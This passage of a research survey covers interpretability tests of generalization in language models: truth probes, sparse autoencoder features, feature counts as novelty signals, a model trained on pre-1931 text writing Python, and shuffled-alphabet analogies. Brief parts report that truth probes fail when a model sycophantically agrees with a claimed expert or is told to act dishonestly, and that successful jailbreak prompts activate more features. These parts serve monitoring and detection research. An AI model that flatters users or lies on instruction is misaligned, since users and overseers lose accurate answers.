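Changing the kind of truth gives a more mixed picture than changing the wording. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on five kinds of statement in Llama 3.3 70B:

- true by definition, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- true as a matter of fact, such as the boiling point of water
- true by logic
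- true within a work of fiction, such as Frodo carrying the Ring
- ethical, such as telling a jury the correct information

Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but they failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUC of about 0.55. In the first, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted true statements as lies because they broke that instruction. Under this labeling, a probe that tracked only literal truth would score near 0 and one that tracked only the instruction would score near 1, so the probes evidently tracked neither cleanly.

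A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside specific ones, and that a probe trained on a single kind of data can miss the general ones.

However, a joint probe can succeed without a shared concept. Suppose the truth of factual statements lies along the first coordinate and the truth of ethical statements along the second. A probe with weights (1, 1) could work for both, even though the model represents them separately. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility. The transfer between the five kinds of statement is stronger evidence of a shared concept, because each of those probes was trained on only one kind.

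To separate the general directions from the specific ones, the researchers trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations and trained another probe on what remained. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the data. After removing five general directions and several shared by only some kinds of data, they found further directions that worked for one kind and were close to chance on the rest. In another test, they erased the information that predicted one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds still worked on their own data but transferred to only some of the other kinds. This suggests that some directions are shared by a few kinds of truth but not all.

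They also compared the probes' directions using a version of cosine similarity that takes the variation in the test data into account:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √( (w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes, and Σ describes how the test activations vary. Suppose the weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so the probes look almost opposite. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, the new measure is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83, because the weights differ only in the second coordinate, along which the activations vary much less.

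This measure accounted for 98% of the variation (R²) in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is partly expected, because the formula is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on the same kind of data and worked almost perfectly, so a probe that agrees with it must also do well. The measure helps to explain why earlier researchers found nearly perpendicular truth directions that still transferred to some extent. It can't predict transfer to a new kind of statement without a probe already trained on labeled examples of that kind.

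The evidence that models use these directions was weaker. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a specific truth direction raised the odds of the right answer to a factual question over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while adding the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with agreement with the user, which doesn't help with factual questions. The general direction may be useful for monitoring a model even if the model doesn't rely on it, but in that case it would be closer to an inert representation than to a concept the model reasons with.

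These results are compatible with the decline that Haller and colleagues found when they changed the text of statements but kept the facts the same. Ying and colleagues kept the text clean and changed what made a statement true. An obvious next test would be to find the general direction using clean English statements and then apply it unchanged to misspelled, reordered and translated ones.

### Autoencoder features for "answerability"

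Sparse autoencoder features could avoid some of these problems, because researchers don't fit them to a particular set of labels. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Gemma 2 with another abstract concept, whether the model has enough information to answer a question. For example, a model can't calculate n × t if the prompt gives values only for n and u.

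Researchers searched about 131,000 features for those that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions about short passages. On similar questions, the best features were about 80% accurate, compared with 90% for a linear probe. They then tested the same features and probe on equations, yes-or-no questions, questions about celebrities and another set of passages.

Both methods transferred unevenly. At layer 31, several features and the probe did well on equations, and a few features matched the probe on the other passages. The features did badly on the yes-or-no questions, and the probe did badly on the celebrities. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original kind of question but not on the new kinds.

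At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found features that worked well on the yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but the first search had not selected them. A standard search can therefore miss useful features. With so many candidates, though, some features may separate a particular dataset because of an accidental difference in wording. A good feature for each dataset is also weaker evidence of abstraction than one feature that works for all of them.

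### Counting active features

An unfamiliar input may also change how many features are active. Suresh and colleagues tested this in a small GPT-2 model they had trained only on simple children's stories without typos, so misspelled text was new to it. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in layer 6 than for the clean text. Extra tokens can't explain the increase, because the model read one character at a time and the typos didn't change the length of the text.

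Llama 3.1 8B showed a smaller increase in active features. On a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions that appear in the training data, putting typos in 75% of the words activated up to 10% more features and lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%. On the original MMLU, typos in only 5% of the words lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. This difference may mean that Llama had memorized some of the original questions and that small changes disrupted its recall.

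Suresh and colleagues call the extra features spurious because they are not active for the clean text. Their data show that more features are active, but not that the extra ones are mistaken. For example, a feature for misspelled words would be new but correct. To show that the model was misreading the text, they would have to check what the extra features represent and whether removing them restores the right answer.

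They combined the features with the autoencoder's reconstruction error into a single score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation x, divided by the typical error s. In the second term, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often it fires on training text. Rare features raise the score most because, with natural logarithms, a feature that fires 1% of the time has a weight of about 4.6, while one that fires half the time has a weight of 0.

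In the small model, this score had an AUC of 0.82 for separating clean stories from ones with typos in 20% of their words. The AUC was 0.57 for the model's uncertainty about the next token and 0.76 for the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the center of the training activations relative to their usual variation. The score also varied sensibly with style, averaging 528 for the original stories, 558 for modern poetry and 600 for Shakespeare. But on stories with few typos, the three measures hardly correlated, so they can't all be measuring the same kind of novelty.

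Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, found a similar increase in larger shifts. These are the average numbers of active features:

| Input | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.0 | 60.3 |
| Computer code | 60.0 | 64.3 |
| Random tokens | 78.9 | 78.3 |

The averages differ, but individual inputs overlap heavily. For Gemma, the standard deviation on English was 16.5, about four times the difference between the English and code averages. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal suggest treating more than 500 active features as a warning sign, since English never exceeded 237. But given the average and spread for random tokens, this threshold could catch at most 5% of them.

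Adversarial prompts, which people write to get around a model's refusals, are another class of unusual input. Suresh and colleagues found that, among 9,938 such prompts, successful ones activated more features in Llama 3.1 8B than unsuccessful ones. A classifier based on the number of extra features distinguished the two groups 68% of the time. This is also weak evidence about novelty, because a prompt can succeed for reasons other than being unfamiliar.

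Another measure appears to give the opposite result. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that activations at the end of the network become more concentrated when a task is harder or less familiar. They measured how much of each activation vector's squared length comes from its largest numbers. In the vector (3, 1, 1, 1), the largest number accounts for 9/12, or 75%. The trend was clear when they averaged over whole datasets, but noisy for single inputs.

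The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. An input could activate more autoencoder features in the middle of a network and still produce a final vector with a few large numbers. Jin and colleagues also varied difficulty in ways that don't make the text look strange, such as adding wrong answer options to a multiple-choice question.

A feature count could still be a useful internal measure of novelty, because researchers can calculate it before the model answers and without access to the training data. However, the count also depends on the autoencoder, which has its own training text and may reconstruct unfamiliar activations badly even when the model handles them well. A detailed paragraph may also activate more features than a simple one without being less familiar.

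Like perplexity, the count may miss a new rule stated in ordinary words, such as an invented meaning for "#". This kind of novelty matters most for in-context inference. Researchers could test whether the count misses such rules by comparing a standard operation with an invented one while keeping the prompt's wording fixed.

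## Tests on material known to be absent from training

A researcher who tests Llama on an unusual rule can rarely prove that nothing like it was in the training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model only on text older than the subject of the test, or by inventing an alphabet for the test. Both methods control novelty better than most experiments that look inside models, but researchers have mainly used them to score answers, without examining the model's activations.

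### Python for a model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and legal cases. They chose this cutoff because later works are still under copyright in the United States. The cutoff also predates digital computers and Python, the programming language in their test, which appeared in 1991.

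The prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions, followed by a problem from HumanEval, a standard test of writing functions from short descriptions. A model solved a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts was correct. The researchers tested several pairs of models. Both models in a pair had the same architecture, but one had trained on old text and the other on web text, which includes code.

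The models trained on old text did far worse than their twins, but improved slowly with scale. Their correct solutions were all either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

In the most interesting success, the prompt gave Talkie the encoding function for a cipher that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and asked for the decoding function. If we number the letters from 0, "x" is 23. The encoder adds 5 to get 28, takes the remainder after division by 26, which is 2, and writes "c". The decoder subtracts 5 from 2 to get −3, which has a remainder of 23, and writes "x". Talkie copied the encoder and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

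That is possible, but with 100 attempts, random guessing would also do well on this problem. The line of code has four arithmetic operators. If a program copied the line and replaced one operator at random with one of four others, it would have 16 possible edits. Only one is right, but the program would find it within 100 attempts 99.8% of the time. Talkie may have done something much more sensible than this, but the share of its attempts that succeeded would be better evidence than the fact that one did.

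The task is also only partly new to talkie. People used ciphers and undid addition by subtraction long before 1931, so talkie could have learned both ideas from its training text. It had to pick up the notation from the prompt and connect it to those ideas.

### Differences between the twins

Besides lacking code, talkie's training data differs from its web-trained twin's because every page of the old text had to be transcribed from paper. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie does about as well as its twin on core language understanding and numeracy, but worse on average across standard tests, even excluding questions that would make no sense in 1930. Some of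 the gap in programming may therefore come from noisy text.

Some later text also leaked into the training data, through documents with wrong dates or old books with modern introductions and footnotes. The team filtered for anachronisms, but talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The leaks don't seem to have made it a modern model. It gave lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930 than to those of earlier events. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, its base version did best when scored on the probabilities it gave to possible answers. It also manages only one-line programs, and we would expect more if much code had leaked in. Searching the corpus would be a better check. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, noted at the launch that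 talkie's weights were openly licensed and hoped the team would release the training data too.

ricdomolm later trained talkie further on 100,000 records of coding agents at work, as reported in *talkie-1930-coder* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Talkie then solved 4.48% of 446 real software tasks, compared with 5.75% for the twin after the same training, a difference about as large as its uncertainty. Talkie can evidently learn some programming, but this training changed its weights, so the result isn't evidence that it can infer how to program from the prompt alone.

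Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026, but no larger successor seems to have appeared by early December. Other models of this kind are smaller. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained one with 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes the Ranke-4B family, with 4 billion weights and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

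### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers can also invent new test problems. Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies in the 1980s as a simple way to study how people reason by analogy. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what does "i j k l" become? Most people answer "i j k m", because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

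In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 letter-string analogy problems without any solved examples. It scored higher than the average of 57 students on most types of problem. But the ordinary alphabet appears throughout the training data, so GPT-3 might have relied on letter sequences it had already seen.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced counterfactual tasks to test whether models rely on having seen the usual version of a task in training. These tasks keep the procedure the same but change an assumption that usually holds, for example by asking for sums in base 9, where 27 + 14 is 42. A model with a general procedure should do about as well on both versions. GPT-4 and three other models usually scored above chance on the altered version but worse than on the usual one.

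Damian Hodel and Jevin West applied the same idea to letter strings in 2023, using this alphabet:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

In a reordered alphabet where "n" follows "t" and "s" follows "c", if "b f z t" becomes "b f z n", then "p d i c" should become "p d i s". GPT-3 did substantially worse than people on nearly all types of problem.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a more systematic test. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols. For the simplest problems, these were the average scores over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one:

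| | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 75.4% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% |

People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell when the alphabet changed, especially with symbols. The difference between people and models was smaller on harder problems. When the target also differed from the example in some way, such as being longer or reversed, people were right 35.8% of the time and GPT-3 33.3%.

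### Did the models fail at counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet also tests counting, because a solver has to convert letters to positions. In Hodel and West's alphabet, for example, "b f z t" occupies positions 6, 7, 8, 9. If it changes to the letters at 6, 7, 8, 10, then "p d i c", at 21, 22, 23, 24, should change to the letters at 21, 22, 23, 25. Language models of the time were bad at counting items in a list, so they might have failed for that reason even if they were capable of the analogy.

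When GPT-4 could write and run code, it often used the code to look up letters' positions without being told to, and it then performed about as well as people. It solved 40 of 60 problems that used neighboring letters and 30 of 60 that skipped a letter. Results were nearly identical with a new alphabet, so GPT-4 had not simply memorized the published problems.

Many of GPT-4's errors were also reasonable. For example, sorting "x k l y w" by the alphabet above gives "x y l k w", and sorting "h r q a j" gives "j r q a h". But someone might instead notice that the second and fourth letters changed places in the first string, and answer "h a q r j" for the second. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 followed a valid alternative rule like this one, and the rate was similar for people.

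Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the task requires counting. A solver needs to know which letter comes after "c", not that "c" is the 24th letter. When asked directly, GPT-4 found the next letter or symbol every time and the previous one at least 97% of the time, but still did badly on the analogies.

They found a similar weakness in a task with no alphabet, filling in a missing number in a grid. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7% when the gap was no longer always in the bottom-right corner, although it correctly identified the gap's position in all nine cases they checked. People's accuracy rose slightly with the same change. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4's accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols aren't always the problem.

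Lewis and Mitchell have the better argument about problems with neighboring letters. But GPT-4's success with code shows that it could often work out the rule and needed help applying it. Both sides could be partly right, since a model may have the idea of a successor and still struggle to apply it to an order it has just read.

### Models in 2026

Newer models can do much better. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them 1,200 problems each from the set that Webb and colleagues had used:

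| Model | Neighboring letters | Skipping a letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People had scored 51.5% on the problems that skip a letter. The best models therefore no longer have the difficulty that Lewis and Mitchell found, at least with this alphabet. The result doesn't settle the argument about counting, because the models could reason at length before answering, and Long and colleagues don't say whether the models could also run code.

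The low scores also need careful interpretation. Qwen3.8 solved only 3% of problems that skip a letter and require fixing a wrong letter in the sequence, and GLM-5.3 solved 7%. When GPT-4 attempted ten such problems with code, none of its answers matched the expected ones, but all ten followed a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues accepted only the expected answer, so some of the errors they counted for Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.3 may be reasonable too.

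All five models may also have trained on the shuffled alphabet and its problems, which have been online since 2023. Exposure can't fully explain GPT-5.4's success, because other recent models did much worse. Still, a test with new alphabets would be more convincing and easy to run.

### Abstraction or an edited example

For the decoder, Talkie had to pick up Python's notation from the prompt alone. For the letter strings, the other models had to follow a new alphabetical order that they could learn only from the prompt. Copying would be enough to solve some of the problems, though.

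Suppose a problem asks a model to extend "p d i c" by one letter. The alphabet in the prompt contains "c s", so an induction circuit can find "c" and copy "s". This gives the right answer even though the circuit does not represent the alphabet's order. If the example skips a letter, the answer should be "p d i c e", but copying still gives "s". With code execution, GPT-4 made no errors on extension problems with neighboring letters, but when it had to skip a letter, it got nine of ten wrong, each time by continuing with the neighboring letter. Webb and colleagues attribute these errors to trouble with counting, but copying would produce the same errors.

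Replacing the last letter is harder to explain by simple copying. After "p d i", an induction circuit would continue with "c", as in the original string, but the right answer is "s". A model has to find "c" first and then the letter after it. It could do this with the successor concept it uses for the ordinary alphabet, or with a procedure it puts together for this one prompt.

The same ambiguity affects the cipher. Talkie may have used the fact that decoding reverses encoding, or it may have learned from the examples that a second function is often a slightly altered copy of the first. Better test items can separate particular explanations, but each new item rules out only the shortcuts that someone has thought of. For instance, if the encoder subtracted 5, the decoder would have to add 5, and a model that merely tends to produce minus signs would fail.

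### Tracing a concept from old text to new code

A more informative experiment would look for the concept inside a model like talkie, whose training text should contain no code. Nobody seems to have studied talkie's internal features in this way. The closest work is *GPT and Prejudice* (2025), which trained a model only on Jane Austen's novels and found sparse autoencoder features for gender, class and societal duty. These features describe what the novels contain, and the study used them to explore the novels. It did not test the model on a subject that Austen never wrote about. Li and Webb combined known training data with interventions, but they tested their small models on the same rules used in training.

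For talkie, the researchers could start with ordinary sentences in the style of its training text, some about undoing an action and others about repeating it. The difference between the model's average activations on the two groups would give a direction for "inverse". They would finalize this direction before showing the model any Python. They should use the base version of talkie, because the team trained the chat version partly on conversations with Claude.

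The next step would be to vary both the encoder and the request:

| Encoder in the prompt | Function to write | Operator needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 | Decoder | − |
| Adds 5 | Another encoder | + |
| Subtracts 5 | Decoder | + |
| Subtracts 5 | Another encoder | − |

The first and last prompts need the same operator for different reasons. Researchers could patch the part of the activation along the "inverse" direction from the first prompt into the last. The answer should change to a plus sign if that part carries the idea of reversing an operation, but stay the same if it carries only a preference for minus signs. Yang, Campbell and colleagues used the same method with ABA and ABB patterns.

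The researchers would also have to remove the direction and compare the damage with that from removing other directions that vary as much. If the model then stopped choosing the right operator for decoders but still wrote encoders correctly, this would be good evidence that it applies a concept from old prose to Python. If the model failed this way only when the researchers removed the heads that copy from the encoder, editing would be the better explanation. The model could also do both, since copying the rest of the line is a sensible way to write a decoder.

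Researchers could supply the start of the line and measure how talkie divides the probability between plus and minus. Talkie then wouldn't need to write whole programs, which it rarely does correctly, and the result wouldn't depend on counting one success in 100 attempts. Repeating the test on the twin would show whether a model that has seen code uses the same concept or something more specific to programming.

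This design would still require searching the training corpus for leaked code. A sparse autoencoder trained only on old text might handle Python badly, but fitting a direction on prose makes the autoencoder unnecessary.

The same approach could work for letter strings. Researchers could fit a direction for "next" on days, months and numbers, then test whether the model uses it with a newly invented alphabet. This may be the harder experiment, because Opiełka and colleagues found no vector for "next" that stayed the same even between familiar lists and rows of letters.
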